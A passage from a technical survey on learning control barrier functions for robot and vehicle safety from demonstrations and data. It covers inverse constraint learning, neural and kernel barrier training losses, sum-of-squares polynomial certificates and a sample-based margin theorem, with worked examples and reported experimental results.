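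Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set by learning one constraint for each of several machines and keeping only the states that all the constraints exclude. For two machines that brake at 5 and 10 m/s², the boundaries at 20 m/s are 40 and 20 m from the wall, so both constraints exclude only the states within 20 m. The recovered boundary approaches the wall only if one of the machines can stop almost instantly.

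### From an inferred constraint to a neural barrier

Yuxuan Yang and Hussein Sibai turn the inferred constraint into a control barrier function in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. They assume known dynamics and a known reference controller, which is designed for the task without regard to safety, so they can replace the trained policy in the first step with a safety filter on the reference controller.

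Each round begins with simulated runs of the reference controller from random starting states. A visited state counts as unsafe if its constraint value c is at least a threshold δ, and as safe otherwise. A neural network h then learns to match these labels and to satisfy the derivative condition at the safe transitions. The filter built from h corrects the reference controller in new simulations. The round ends with an update to c, in which a squared penalty pushes c towards 1 at the states these simulations visit and towards −1 at the expert's states.

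If the filtered controller visits a state p times and the expert q times, this penalty is smallest at c = (p − q)/(p + q). For a network that fits the data perfectly, a threshold of δ = 0.6 therefore marks a state as unsafe if the filtered controller visits it at least four times as often as the expert.

To save time, Yang and Sibai usually train h only in the last round. In earlier rounds, they search a grid of controls and, among those whose next state c allows, pick the one closest to the reference controller's choice. Looking one step ahead is enough if c already excludes the unrecoverable states, because every recoverable state has some control that leads to another recoverable state.

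The experiments covered four simulated systems: a robot that sets its velocity directly, an inverted pendulum, a car moving at constant speed, and a planar quadrotor with six state variables. One baseline was the method of Lindemann and colleagues. Another used behaviour cloning to find controls that the expert would be unlikely to choose and labelled the resulting states unsafe. For comparison, the experiments included a barrier trained on the same simulated states with the true labels. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision and the percentage that reached the goal.

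| System | Lindemann and colleagues: collision / success | Inferred labels: collision / success | True labels: collision / success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-controlled robot | 0.0 / 9.8 | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Constant-speed car | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Planar quadrotor | 75.0 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

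The behaviour-cloning baseline collided in 2.8% of the pendulum runs and 65.7% of the quadrotor runs. The inferred labels were nearly as good as the true ones on the first three systems, but led to more than ten times as many collisions on the quadrotor. Training h in every round reduced the quadrotor's collision rate to 9.3%, still far above 1.5%, and took about 25% longer.

The tests also favour the method in several ways. The experts were safety filters applied to reference controllers, so they deviated from the task only for safety. Human drivers also deviate for other reasons, and Yang and Sibai note that the constraint would then forbid some safe states too. The off-route problem still appeared in these tests. The velocity-controlled robot's demonstrations stayed near the obstacle, and the constraint also forbade the region farther away. The new method could learn from many simulated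 runs of the reference controller, which the baselines did not use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label quality.

The failure set has a simple formula in all four systems, so the experiments don't test tailgating, which is one of the method's motivations. This matters for choosing δ, to which the results are very sensitive. Yang and Sibai used values from 0.3 to 0.6 and recommend searching for the best one on validation data. If the search ranks the candidates by collisions, someone has to be able to recognise a collision, and the method was supposed to work without that knowledge.

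### Imitation without actions or a known task

Anubhav Vishwakarma and colleagues need neither recorded controls nor a task reward in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*. They start from adversarial imitation, in which one network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's transitions from the learner's, and the learner gets a reward for transitions that look like the expert's. Their change is to give the discriminator the form

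D(x, x′) = h(x′) − h(x) + α(h(x)),

where x′ is the state after x. For a system that moves in discrete steps, D ≥ 0 is the derivative condition. Training raises D on expert transitions and lowers it on the learner's, while also pushing h above zero at expert states and below zero at the learner's. It therefore treats everything the learner does as unsafe. This is roughly right at the start, but as the learner improves, its states overlap with the expert's and the two demands conflict. Nothing in the training proves that h satisfies the derivative condition throughout C.

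In a simulated maze with a wall that was absent during training, they combined this discriminator with three imitation algorithms, and none of the three collided. Without the discriminator, two of the algorithms collided in 20.5% and 12.3% of runs. The third, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, still had no collisions, and it earned more reward during training than the version with the barrier. On a small real car, with 20 trials per method, both barrier versions avoided all collisions, while their counterparts without a barrier collided 10 and 6 times. One barrier version reached the goal 13 times, but the other reached it only once, so its lack of collisions is little evidence of safe driving. Even for the better version, 20 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

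The barrier's inputs limit what these results can show. The barrier h receives the car's position and whether an obstacle occupies the map cell beneath it. The experts never drove through occupied cells, so h can learn to reject such cells wherever they appear, which makes its handling of a new wall less surprising than it sounds. It does not receive the car's speed, so at a given position h is the same for a slow car that can stop and a fast one that cannot. The planner in the more successful version simulates several steps ahead, which can partly make up for this. Vishwakarma and colleagues also warn that their barriers may reject safe behaviour when the expert shows only a few of the possible strategies.

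### Asking people where the boundary is

Sometimes the simplest way to identify unsafe states is to ask users to show them. In *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) present SECURE, a method that lets users demonstrate both safe and "near-dangerous" states. To teach a robot that serves coffee, a participant moves an arm around the stationary robot and indicates which distances feel too close, then does the same for the tilt of the cup. SECURE uses these near-dangerous states as negative examples. Avoiding them prevents real harm if they completely surround the harmful states, because the robot would have to pass through them first. A user may want far more distance than physical safety requires, and SECURE accommodates that preference.

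In a kitchen test with a knife, SECURE had no unsafe episodes out of ten, whereas both imitation baselines were unsafe in all ten. The coffee study, with twelve participants, compared barriers trained on each person's own data with barriers trained on everyone's. Individual barriers got slightly higher safety ratings when the task policy was trained on pooled data and lower ratings when it was trained on individual data. None of the differences was statistically significant, so it is still unclear whether personal barriers are worth the effort.

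SECURE trains h only to have the correct signs. The filter enforces the derivative condition by sampling controls until it finds enough that satisfy it. If the users' negative examples don't cover the unrecoverable states, there may be no such control. Yang and colleagues also note that demonstrating undesirable states can be too dangerous, as in autonomous driving.

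## Fitting a neural or kernel barrier when the dynamics are known

Once every training state is labeled safe or unsafe, the simplest way to obtain h is to train a classifier. Srinivasan, Dabholkar and colleagues (2020) did this in *Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions Using a Supervised Machine Learning Approach* for a simulated robot with a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to obstacles in each direction. Each point where a beam hits an obstacle is labeled unsafe, and the point a fixed distance back along the beam is labeled safe. A support vector machine then fits h to separate the two groups. The penalty is infinite for classifying an unsafe point as safe and finite for the opposite error, so h is below zero at every point labeled unsafe.

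In ten runs among five obstacles in a 3.2 by 2 unit workspace, the resulting filter steered the robot along nearly the same paths as the true distance function. The Fréchet distance, roughly the largest gap between two paths, averaged 0.056 when the classifier had the whole map and 0.093 when it was refitted from each new scan.

This is the support vector machine that Robey and colleagues object to. The safety proof assumes that the fitted h is a valid barrier, and the experiment could not have exposed an invalid one. The simulated robot obeys dx/dt = u with no limit on u, so dh/dt = ∇h·u, and moving along the gradient makes h rise as fast as necessary. Where the gradient is zero, dh/dt is also zero, which satisfies the derivative condition when h ≥ 0. For this robot, every smooth function therefore satisfies the condition on its own certified set, which is not true for the braking car.

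### The constrained program

Robey and colleagues build the derivative condition into the fit. They minimise the norm ‖h‖ subject to three sets of constraints:

h(x_i) ≥ γ_s at every positive,

h(x_i) ≤ −γ_u at every negative,

∇h(x_i)·(f(x_i) + g(x_i)u_i) + α(h(x_i)) ≥ γ_d at every recorded pair (x_i, u_i).

They also bound the Lipschitz constants of h and of the left side of the derivative constraint. The margins allow both functions to vary between samples, and minimising the norm favours functions that vary slowly. The pairs need not form complete trajectories, since each constraint involves only one state and one control.

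A barrier requires only one allowed control that satisfies the derivative condition, so the program tests the one the expert used. If that control passes, a safe control exists. The expert's control is also within the actuator limits if the expert drove the same machine.

When the expert's control fails the constraint, another control might still satisfy it. Suppose the car is d = 50 m from the wall and moving at v = 20 m/s, and the barrier is the cautious h = d − v²/8, which assumes brakes of 4 m/s². At this state h = 0. Coasting makes h fall at 20 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² holds it constant, and braking at 5 m/s² makes it rise at 5 m/s. Of these three actions, only braking at 5 m/s² satisfies the constraint with a positive γ_d. If the log contains a driver coasting at this state, the program has to reject the barrier even though it is valid.

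This is why Robey and colleagues want experts to demonstrate how to move away from danger. The rate dh/dt is the length of ∇h times the speed of the state times the cosine of the angle between ∇h and the state's velocity. When an expert moves along the boundary, the cosine is zero and α(h) is almost zero, so neither dh/dt nor α(h) can supply the margin. An expert who heads straight back into the safe region produces a large dh/dt even if h is not steep. Stronger actuators make such retreats easier. However, someone has to go near the boundary to record a retreat, so logs of drivers who always keep a comfortable distance contain none.

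### When the program is convex

The program above is convex if the Lipschitz bounds are left out, α(h) = κh, and h is linear in its parameters, meaning h(x) = θ·φ(x) for a fixed list of features φ. Every local minimum is then also a global one, so a standard solver can find the best solution or establish that none exists. Robey and colleagues compute the Lipschitz bounds after solving, then adjust the margins and solve again if the bounds are too large.

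The gradient of h is then linear in θ as well. If Dφ is the matrix of derivatives of the features and v_i = f(x_i) + g(x_i)u_i is the recorded motion, the derivative constraint becomes

θ·(Dφ(x_i)v_i + κφ(x_i)) ≥ γ_d.

Because the control is fixed, the expression in brackets is a known vector, so this inequality is linear in θ, like the other two. If any allowed control could be used, two values of θ might satisfy the inequality with different controls, and their average might not satisfy it with either.

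Random Fourier features are the case that Robey and colleagues work out. They use ℓ features of the form

φ_j(x) = √(2/ℓ) cos(w_j·x + b_j),

with random frequencies w_j and phases b_j that stay fixed during the fit. With Gaussian frequencies, the features approximate a Gaussian kernel, the same kind that Srinivasan and colleagues used in their classifier. Their two-dimensional ring example needed 200 features, so the solver had 200 unknowns. The features also explain the choice of objective. The Lipschitz constant of h is at most √(2/ℓ)‖W‖‖θ‖, where W is the matrix with rows w_j, so a smaller ‖θ‖ directly lowers the bound. Lindemann and colleagues keep the program convex for linear parametrisations, under mild assumptions, even after allowing for errors in the model and the sensors.

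### The penalty form for neural networks

A neural network is not linear in its weights, so the program loses its convexity, and solving it with hard constraints becomes expensive. Robey and colleagues therefore turn each constraint into a penalty and minimise

‖θ‖² + λ_s Σ [γ_s − h(x_i)]₊ + λ_u Σ [h(x_i) + γ_u]₊ + λ_d Σ [γ_d − ∇h(x_i)·(f(x_i) + g(x_i)u_i) − α(h(x_i))]₊.

Here [z]₊ is z if z is positive and zero otherwise, so a sample that meets its constraint adds no penalty. The λ_s sum penalizes each positive by the amount h falls short of γ_s, and the λ_u sum penalizes each negative by the amount h exceeds −γ_u. The λ_d sum runs over the recorded pairs and penalizes any shortfall in the derivative constraint. The ‖θ‖² term discourages large weights.

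Since the loss contains ∇h, the network must be smooth. The common ReLU activation is not smooth, because its gradient jumps at zero. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey by Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), recommends activation functions such as tanh or softplus for continuous-time barriers.

The loss can trade one condition against another, which the constrained program never does. The balance depends on the weights:

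| Weight | Too small | Too large |
|---|---|---|
| λ_s (positives) | Demonstrated states fall outside C, and the filter interferes with ordinary safe behaviour | C takes in mislabelled positives even where the derivative condition fails |
| λ_u (negatives) | C spreads over known failures | C retreats from the negatives and loses safe states |
| λ_d (derivative) | h becomes an ordinary classifier | h flattens out and stops distinguishing safe states from unsafe ones |
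| All three, relative to ‖θ‖² | h shrinks to zero everywhere | h can become steep and irregular between samples |

The flattening follows from the formula. Suppose h equals a constant c everywhere. Its gradient is zero, so with α(h) = κh the derivative penalty is [γ_d − κc]₊, which vanishes once c ≥ γ_d/κ. If c is also at least γ_s, the penalty on the positives is also zero, and the loss is just λ_u(c + γ_u) for each negative. When λ_u is small or there are few negatives, this loss can be lower than that of any function the training finds that separates the states. The number of samples matters because the penalties are sums. The survey by Dawson and colleagues instead averages each penalty over its samples, so a long log does not outweigh a few negatives.

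If h is a constant c ≥ 0, it certifies every state as safe, including the failures, and the filter never changes a control because 0 ≥ −α(c) always holds. With a large λ_u, training may instead converge to the constant h = −γ_u. Then C is empty, and the filter's condition becomes 0 ≥ κγ_u, which no control can satisfy.

The derivative penalty can also be zero simply because the network is steep. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020), which concerns systems with no control to choose, applies that penalty only to samples in a narrow band around h = 0. Training often produced a function so steep that no samples fell in the band, so the penalty was zero without the condition having been tested. Changing the width of the band did not help. The values at labelled states also tended to stop just past their margins, so training included a small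 reward for going further. The reward was capped so that training could not improve one term indefinitely while neglecting the others.

A barrier can be correct even when its loss is above zero. With γ_s = 3, for example, a positive sample at h = 1 is penalized even though it is safely inside C. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) trains with stricter conditions than necessary, so that the required conditions may hold even if the loss never reaches zero.

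### Two aircraft in 2020

Robey and colleagues tried the penalty form on their two-aircraft example, which requires the aircraft to stay at least 0.5 units apart. The six-dimensional state consists of two position coordinates and a heading for each aircraft. Each aircraft flies at a speed between 0.1 and 1.0 and turns at a rate of at most 1.0.

Since neither aircraft can stop, some states outside the failure set are unrecoverable. Two aircraft flying head-on at a separation of 0.56 come within about 0.39 of each other even if both slow to 0.1 and turn as hard as they can. The negative samples stop at a separation of 0.55, so only the derivative term could exclude this state.

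One set of demonstrations came from a controller that combined short-range planning with a hand-derived barrier and was started from 400 random states. The other came from the human players, unaided by a controller. The network had two hidden layers of 64 tanh units and trained for 100,000 epochs. A grid search gave the weights λ_s = λ_u = 2 and λ_d = 15 and the margins γ_s = 3, γ_u = 0.5 and γ_d = 0.05.

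In the tests, the aircraft started on opposite sides of a circle of radius 1, facing each other, and would have collided under the planning controller alone. Both learned barriers prevented every collision. The result with human data is more impressive, because the other demonstrations came from a controller that already used a valid barrier. But all the tests were symmetric head-on encounters. Robey and colleagues checked the conditions of their safety proof only for the two-dimensional ring example, so the evidence for the aircraft comes from simulated flights alone.

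### What later recipes changed

Later methods made demonstrations optional. If the dynamics and the failure set are known, these methods can sample states anywhere and label at least the failures automatically. The samples don't include an expert's control, so the derivative term needs a control from another source to show that the barrier condition can be met.

Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, train a second network, which they call a proof controller, for this purpose. They also require the machine to reach a goal. Their function V is zero at the goal and above a level c in the failure set, so c − V corresponds to h. V must satisfy dV/dt ≤ −κV, which for h means dh/dt ≥ κ(c − h). So h must rise until the machine reaches the goal, whereas an ordinary barrier may fall while it is well above zero.

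At each sampled state, they multiply the proof controller's violation by the violation that remains after solving the filter's optimisation problem. If any control satisfies the condition, the product is zero, so V isn't penalised for a poor choice by the proof controller. They impose the condition for several versions of the model at once, for example with different masses or friction. After training, the condition held in most of the state space, but small violations remained at a sparse set of states. They argue that these violations may cause only temporary overshoots, but acknowledge that good simulations don't replace rigorous verification.

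The survey by Dawson and colleagues does not use the second network. Its example is a satellite that must stay within a certain range of distances from another one, again with a six-dimensional state, and the training set contains 100,000 sampled states. At each state, training solves the filter's problem with a heavily penalized slack r, the amount by which the derivative condition may fall short. The average slack then replaces the derivative penalty in the training loss. If the filter's problem includes the actuator limits and the penalty on r is large enough, r is zero exactly where some allowed control satisfies the derivative condition. This tests the definition of a barrier directly, rather than checking one particular control. The weights are 100 for the positives, 100 for the negatives and 1 for the slack, compared with 2, 2 and 15 for the aircraft, so weights that work on one problem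 are a poor guide to those needed for another.

*How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) reports that input limits remain a difficulty in high dimensions. It trains a network to predict the worst safety cost that will occur if the machine follows a nominal policy from a given state, instead of searching for a function that balances these penalties. This is the evasive-manoeuvre construction from the braking car, with the nominal policy in place of full braking, and the policy itself is the witness that safe inputs exist. The paper tests the method in simulation on systems up to an F-16 model with 16 state dimensions, and on hardware with two quadcopters.

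Other methods change where they sample. *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024) trains on ordinary samples for 100 epochs, then adds samples on the boundary, where an error in h matters most, and trains for another 250.

In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2021) train a controller and a barrier together and add a penalty on the angle between ∇h and the motion. A high speed can produce a large dh/dt even when the machine moves almost parallel to the boundary, and then a small error in ∇h can reverse the sign of dh/dt. The penalty trains the controller to turn clearly away from danger, as Robey and colleagues ask human experts to do.

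Their work also shows that a barrier with zero loss can still fail a formal check. This happened for a car following a straight path, a system with only two state variables, after training with γ_s = γ_u = γ_d = 0 reached zero loss on a grid of 256 × 256 states. The barrier passed after they raised γ_d to 0.01 and trained further.

In some recent methods, a training loss of zero proves that the barrier is valid. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) achieves this for systems without control inputs by training on whole sets of states instead of single points. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) does so for a barrier and a policy trained together, using networks whose outputs can change in only one direction as an input increases. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026)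 still uses the older approach. It trains networks with two layers of 64 tanh units on soft penalties, much like the aircraft barrier of 2020, and monitors them during operation because they may not be valid certificates.

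## Fitting a polynomial barrier with sum-of-squares programming

A neural barrier can reach zero training loss and still violate the derivative condition between samples. If h and the dynamics are both polynomials, the optimisation that finds h can also prove the barrier conditions at every state in a region.

### Proving that a polynomial is never negative

A polynomial is a sum of squares if it equals q₁(x)² + … + q_r(x)² for some polynomials q_i, so it is non-negative everywhere. For example, x⁴ − x² + 1 equals (1 − x²)² + x², so it cannot be negative, although this is not obvious from the original form.

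To find such a form, a computer writes the polynomial as z(x)ᵀQz(x), where z lists the monomials up to half the degree and Q is a symmetric matrix. In the example z = (1, x, x²), and matching coefficients leaves one free number a in

Q = [1, 0, a; 0, −1 − 2a, 0; a, 0, 1].

If Q is positive semidefinite (has no negative eigenvalues), factoring it gives the squares. Q is positive semidefinite for every a between −1 and −1/2, and a = −1 gives the two squares above. Searching for a positive semidefinite matrix that satisfies linear equations is a semidefinite program, which is convex.

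A failed search does not prove that the polynomial is negative somewhere. The standard counterexample, due to Theodore Motzkin, is x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, which is never negative but is not a sum of squares.

### From single polynomials to regions

The barrier conditions only have to hold in certain regions. To prove that p ≥ 0 wherever g ≥ 0, one looks for a sum-of-squares polynomial σ, called a multiplier, such that p − σg is also a sum of squares. Then p ≥ σg ≥ 0 wherever g ≥ 0.

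Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*, turn the barrier conditions into constraints of this kind. Suppose S is the set where s(x) ≥ 0, the control limit is Fu ≤ e, and k(x) is a polynomial controller that shows safe controls exist. Apart from extra multipliers that confine the proof to a bounded region, the program requires these three expressions to be sums of squares:

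−h − ε + σs,

e − Fk − μh,

∇h·(f + gk) + λh.

If the first expression is a sum of squares, then h ≤ −ε wherever s ≤ 0, so C lies inside S. If the expression containing e is a sum of squares, the control stays within its limit throughout C. If the expression containing ∇h is a sum of squares, then dh/dt ≥ −λh. The multipliers σ and μ must be sums of squares, but λ can be any polynomial. Setting λ = κ gives the usual derivative condition with α(h) = κh.

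This form also rules out h = x³, the earlier false barrier for the point drifting left. The last expression becomes −3x² + λ(x)x³, which is negative close to x = 0 for every polynomial λ.

If p is strictly positive on a bounded region, suitable multipliers exist under a mild technical condition, but their degree may be very high. Engineers have to choose the degrees in advance, so the program can also fail for a valid barrier. After finding their barriers, Chaubey and colleagues held each one fixed and checked it again, raising the multipliers' degree until the proof succeeded. All the barriers they report passed at degree 12.

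### An example with one state

Take dx/dt = x + u, with failure at |x| > 1. Without control, the state runs away from zero. Let h = 1 − x² and u = −2x. Then dx/dt = −x and dh/dt = 2x², so with κ = 1

dh/dt + h = 1 + x²,

which is a sum of squares. The barrier is therefore valid on the whole interval |x| ≤ 1.

This controller uses controls of up to 2. If the actuator only allows |u| ≤ 0.5, the best control at x = 1 is −0.5. The state still grows at a rate of 0.5, so dh/dt = −1 where h = 0, and the derivative condition fails. Whatever the control, x grows from any value above 0.5. From x = 0.6 under u = −0.5, it reaches 1 after ln 5 ≈ 1.6 time units, so 0.6 is an unrecoverable state.

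Only |x| ≤ 0.5 can be kept. On that interval, h = 0.25 − x² and u = −x hold the state still, so dh/dt = 0 and λ = 0 satisfies the derivative constraint. For the limit u ≥ −0.5, the multiplier μ = 1 gives

0.5 − x − (0.25 − x²) = (x − 0.5)²,

and the other limit gives (x + 0.5)². These squares prove that the controller never exceeds its limits in C. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives a similar example. A sum-of-squares program that leaves out the input limits would certify x = 0.6, with a correct proof for a stronger actuator than the machine has.

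### Searching for the barrier and the controller together

In the example, h and u were given. If the program has to find both, with h = a − bx² and u = −kx, then dh/dt = 2b(k − 1)x², which contains the product of the unknowns b and k. Constraints with such products are called bilinear. In the general program, the bilinear products μh, λh and ∇h·gk make the problem non-convex.

The usual remedy is to alternate between two convex steps. Chaubey and colleagues start from an allowed controller and solve for h with k, λ and μ fixed, then fix h and solve for k, λ and μ. They also require each new h to be at least a sum-of-squares multiple of the previous one, so that the certified set never shrinks. They stop when a step has no solution or they reach an iteration limit. Alternation does not guarantee the largest certified set, and it needs a starting controller that already works in some region.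 In *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) begin with a small certified set and enlarge it by computing states from which the system can safely reach it in a limited time under an allowed control.

*Convex synthesis and verification of control-Lyapunov and barrier functions with input constraints* (2022) leaves out the controller and verifies a fixed h with a single convex program under input limits, such as a torque limit on each motor. Leaving it out avoids rejecting a barrier just because its safe controller isn't polynomial. It also keeps the program smaller, because the size grows quickly with the controller's degree.

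### Samples that shape the barrier

When the dynamics are known, none of this needs data. Data can still show which states the machine will actually visit, and therefore where the certified set should be.

A polynomial is linear in its coefficients, so the engineer can fit a candidate to the samples with Robey and colleagues' convex program and then test it over the whole region. With h fixed, the search for k and the multipliers is convex, so the test needs no alternation. Alternatively, the engineer can add the sample constraints to the step that solves for h, so that the resulting h satisfies both these constraints and the region-wide conditions.

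As in Robey and colleagues' exact fit, a wrong label can leave the program without a solution. With |u| ≤ 0.5 in the scalar example, no valid barrier is positive at x = 0.8, so labeling this state safe makes the program fail at any polynomial degree. The program can also fail because the degree is too low, and the engineer cannot tell from the solver's output which problem caused the failure.

Chaubey and colleagues also test a method, originally by Wajid and Sankaranarayanan, that uses samples to guide the search but not in the proof. It draws sample states and a finite list of constant controls. It then takes one control at a time and searches for a barrier that the control keeps valid and that covers some of the samples. After finding one, it removes the covered samples and looks for another barrier to cover the rest. Each search is convex because the control is fixed. Later barriers only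 have to satisfy the derivative condition where no earlier barrier is positive, because a machine that enters an earlier certified region can rely on that region's barrier.

Their two test systems were a vehicle with five state variables and a planar multirotor with six, each avoiding a disc of radius 0.1. With 50 samples, the barriers together covered 96.3% of 10,000 random test states for the vehicle and 98.9% for the multirotor. With 1,000 samples, they covered more than 99% for both, and the solver took about 12 seconds for the vehicle and about 26 for the multirotor. A proven barrier remains valid even if a poor choice of samples reduces coverage.

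Both systems contain sines and cosines of the heading θ, which are not polynomials. Chaubey and colleagues replace θ with two variables, c = cos θ and s = sin θ, whose equations dc/dt = −sω and ds/dt = cω are polynomial (ω is the turn rate), and add the constraint c² + s² = 1. This substitution is exact but adds one state variable. They compared it with an alternative that divides the headings into sectors and approximates sine and cosine by straight lines with known error bounds. With that approximation and 50 samples, the same method covered only about 81% of the states for each system.

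The sectors also slowed the alternating search. With 16 sectors, it had to prove 64 versions of the derivative condition instead of one. For the vehicle, it reached 51.1% coverage in 32.8 minutes, compared with 55.9% in 5.9 minutes with the exact substitution. A polynomial in θ can also take different values at −π and π, even though they are the same heading. Without an added constraint, h had opposite signs at these two angles in 38.7% of the pairs tested.

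### Covering every model that fits the log

If the dynamics are unknown but polynomial, a log can replace them. Luppi, Bisoffi and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven design of safe control for polynomial systems*, write the system as

dx/dt = A Z(x) + B W(x)u,

where Z and W contain known monomials and the coefficient matrices A and B are unknown. Each record gives a state, a control and a measured dx/dt, with noise below a known bound. A pair (A, B) is consistent with the record if it predicts dx/dt to within that bound. The true pair must be consistent with every record, so it lies in the intersection of all these sets. Luppi and colleagues enclose the intersection in an ellipsoid and require the invariance condition to hold for every model in it. This again becomes a sum-of-squares constraint, which they solve by alternation.

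The logged trajectories must vary enough to separate the effect of each term in the model. If a car always drives at 20 m/s, then v and v² are constant, and more data at that speed cannot distinguish their contributions to drag. Formally, the recorded values of the monomials and controls must be linearly independent as functions of time. An engineer can check this rank condition directly from the log, and if it fails, more varied driving can fix the problem.

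Luppi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated platoon of two cars. The state consists of both speeds and the gap between the cars. The gap must be at least 5 m plus the distance the rear car travels in 0.2 seconds, and at most 10 m. From 1,000 records with noise of at most 0.001, they obtained a degree-4 barrier whose certified set was about as large as one computed from the exact model. They used physical knowledge to leave out irrelevant monomials, since each extra uncertain coefficient makes the result more conservative. Although the data contain noise, their main theorem covers operation without disturbances. A margin at the boundary adds some robustness.

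The example also omits actuator limits. At its reference point, where both cars travel at 8.5 m/s with an 8 m gap, the published controller commands an acceleration of about 63 m/s² for the rear car, more than six times gravity. Luppi and colleagues explain how to bound the control, but the platoon result does not show how much of the certified set would remain under the limits of real engines and brakes.

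Ashoori, Aminzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Control of Polynomial Systems via Physics-Guided Quadratic Constraints*, need far fewer records. They work in discrete time and restrict the barrier to the form h = c − xᵀPx, so the certified set is an ellipsoid. The program ensures that the next state x⁺ satisfies h(x⁺) ≥ λh(x) under every consistent model and every allowed disturbance, where the decay rate λ is now a fixed number between 0 and 1. For this quadratic form, solving for P⁻¹ instead of P removes the product between barrier and controller, so they don't need to alternate between the two. They also add a physical prior, a rough model with a known error bound.

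The table gives the number of records needed for a guarantee over unlimited time. All three systems were simulated and have three state variables.

| System | Data alone | Data and physical prior | Run time with prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system (a standard chaotic model) | 13 | 2 | 2.2 s |
| Rotating spacecraft | 31 | 15 | 3.4 s |
| Spacecraft with added cubic terms | 35 | 13 | 30.4 s |

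The model for the Lorenz system has ten unknown coefficients per equation, so determining them from data alone would take ten records, even without noise. Two were enough largely because the prior was already accurate, with coefficients within 0.0025 of the true values. The spacecraft needed more records because its disturbances and the error bound on its prior were larger. Ashoori and colleagues acknowledge that an ellipsoid is a poor fit for a safe region with a complicated shape. Their program also places no limit on the control.

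Related methods also use only one trajectory. *Data-Driven Controller Synthesis of Unknown Nonlinear Polynomial Systems via Control Barrier Certificates* (2022) does so in continuous time under a rank condition, and *From a Single Trajectory to Safety Controller Synthesis of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Polynomial* (2024) in discrete time. Nejati and Zamani (2023), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Safety Controllers via Multiple Control Barrier Certificates*, handle systems with a finite list of controls. If no single barrier of the chosen form works, they divide the state space and look for a separate barrier in each part. Samari and Lavaei (2025) extend the data-driven approach to more general nonlinear systems and include input limits.

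Another option is to replace each condition over a region with the same condition at many random samples. For a fixed control or controller, this sampled program is convex in the coefficients of h and does not need polynomial dynamics. It gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. Ashoori and colleagues point out that the samples must be independent, which can require thousands of separate trajectories and usually requires a simulator. The single-trajectory methods avoid this, but their proofs require the list of monomials to include every term in the true dynamics.

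### How the programs grow

For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, z has (n + d)!/(n! d!) entries, and Q has that many rows and columns.

| Degree | State variables | Size of Q | Distinct entries in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 28 × 28 | 406 |
| 4 | 12 | 91 × 91 | 4,186 |
| 6 | 12 | 455 × 455 | 103,740 |

The matrix size depends on the degree of the whole expression, which can be higher than the degree of h. If h has degree 4 and the dynamics have degree 3, then ∇h·f has degree 6. A degree-4 barrier for a twelve-state quadrotor can therefore need the 455 × 455 matrix, and one program contains many such matrices. Chaubey and colleagues' alternating search took 114 minutes to reach its final coverage for the planar multirotor, which has only seven variables after the substitution.

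*Fast Verification of Control Barrier Functions via Linear Programming* (Pond and Hale, 2022) reduces the computation needed by allowing only a smaller family of sums of squares, which linear constraints can describe. On a satellite inspection problem, this cut verification time by more than 95%. However, a valid barrier is more likely to fail the test when the family is smaller.

### When to choose a polynomial

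A polynomial barrier is usually the better choice when the machine has up to about six or seven state variables, its dynamics are polynomial or can be rewritten that way, and the engineer needs a proof. It also suits short logs if the form of the equations and a bound on the noise are known. Chaubey and colleagues cite a report that Fossil 2.0, a tool that searches for neural barriers and proves them, had not finished after 10,000 seconds on the vehicle and multirotor benchmarks. Their own sample-guided method took less than half a minute. The runs were on different computers, and training a neural barrier without proving it would have been much faster.

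A neural barrier is more practical when the state has many variables or includes sensor data such as LiDAR scans, or when a low-degree polynomial cannot fit the safe region. Several polynomials together can fit the region's shape better, but the matrices for each one still grow in the same way.

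## When conditions checked on samples hold everywhere

The conditions on a neural or kernel barrier are usually checked only at finitely many samples, but the machine also moves through the states in between. If the function cannot change quickly, a check at one state also covers nearby states. At 60 m and 20 m/s, the braking car has h = d − v²/10 = 20. Within 4 units of that state, counting 1 m and 1 m/s as one unit each, the speed is at most 24 m/s and h changes by at most 4.9 per unit. It can therefore fall by at most 19.6, so checking this one sample is enough to show that h ≥ 0 at every state within 4 units.

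Robey and colleagues use the margins in their fitting program to extend this argument to all the barrier conditions.

### The margin theorem

D is again the union of the ε-balls around the demonstrated states x_i, here without its outer boundary, so every point of D lies within ε of a state with a recorded control u_i. N is the shell around D, and every point of N must lie within ε_N of one of the negatives.

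Let L_h be an upper bound on the slope of h around the samples. For each recorded control u_i, define

q_i(x) = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u_i) + α(h(x)),

and let L_q bound how fast q_i changes with x while u_i stays fixed. The proof has three steps, and each one compares a point with its nearest sample.

1. **h is negative on the shell.** A point x in N lies within ε_N of a negative, where h ≤ −γ_u. So h(x) ≤ −γ_u + L_h ε_N, which is below zero if ε_N < γ_u/L_h.
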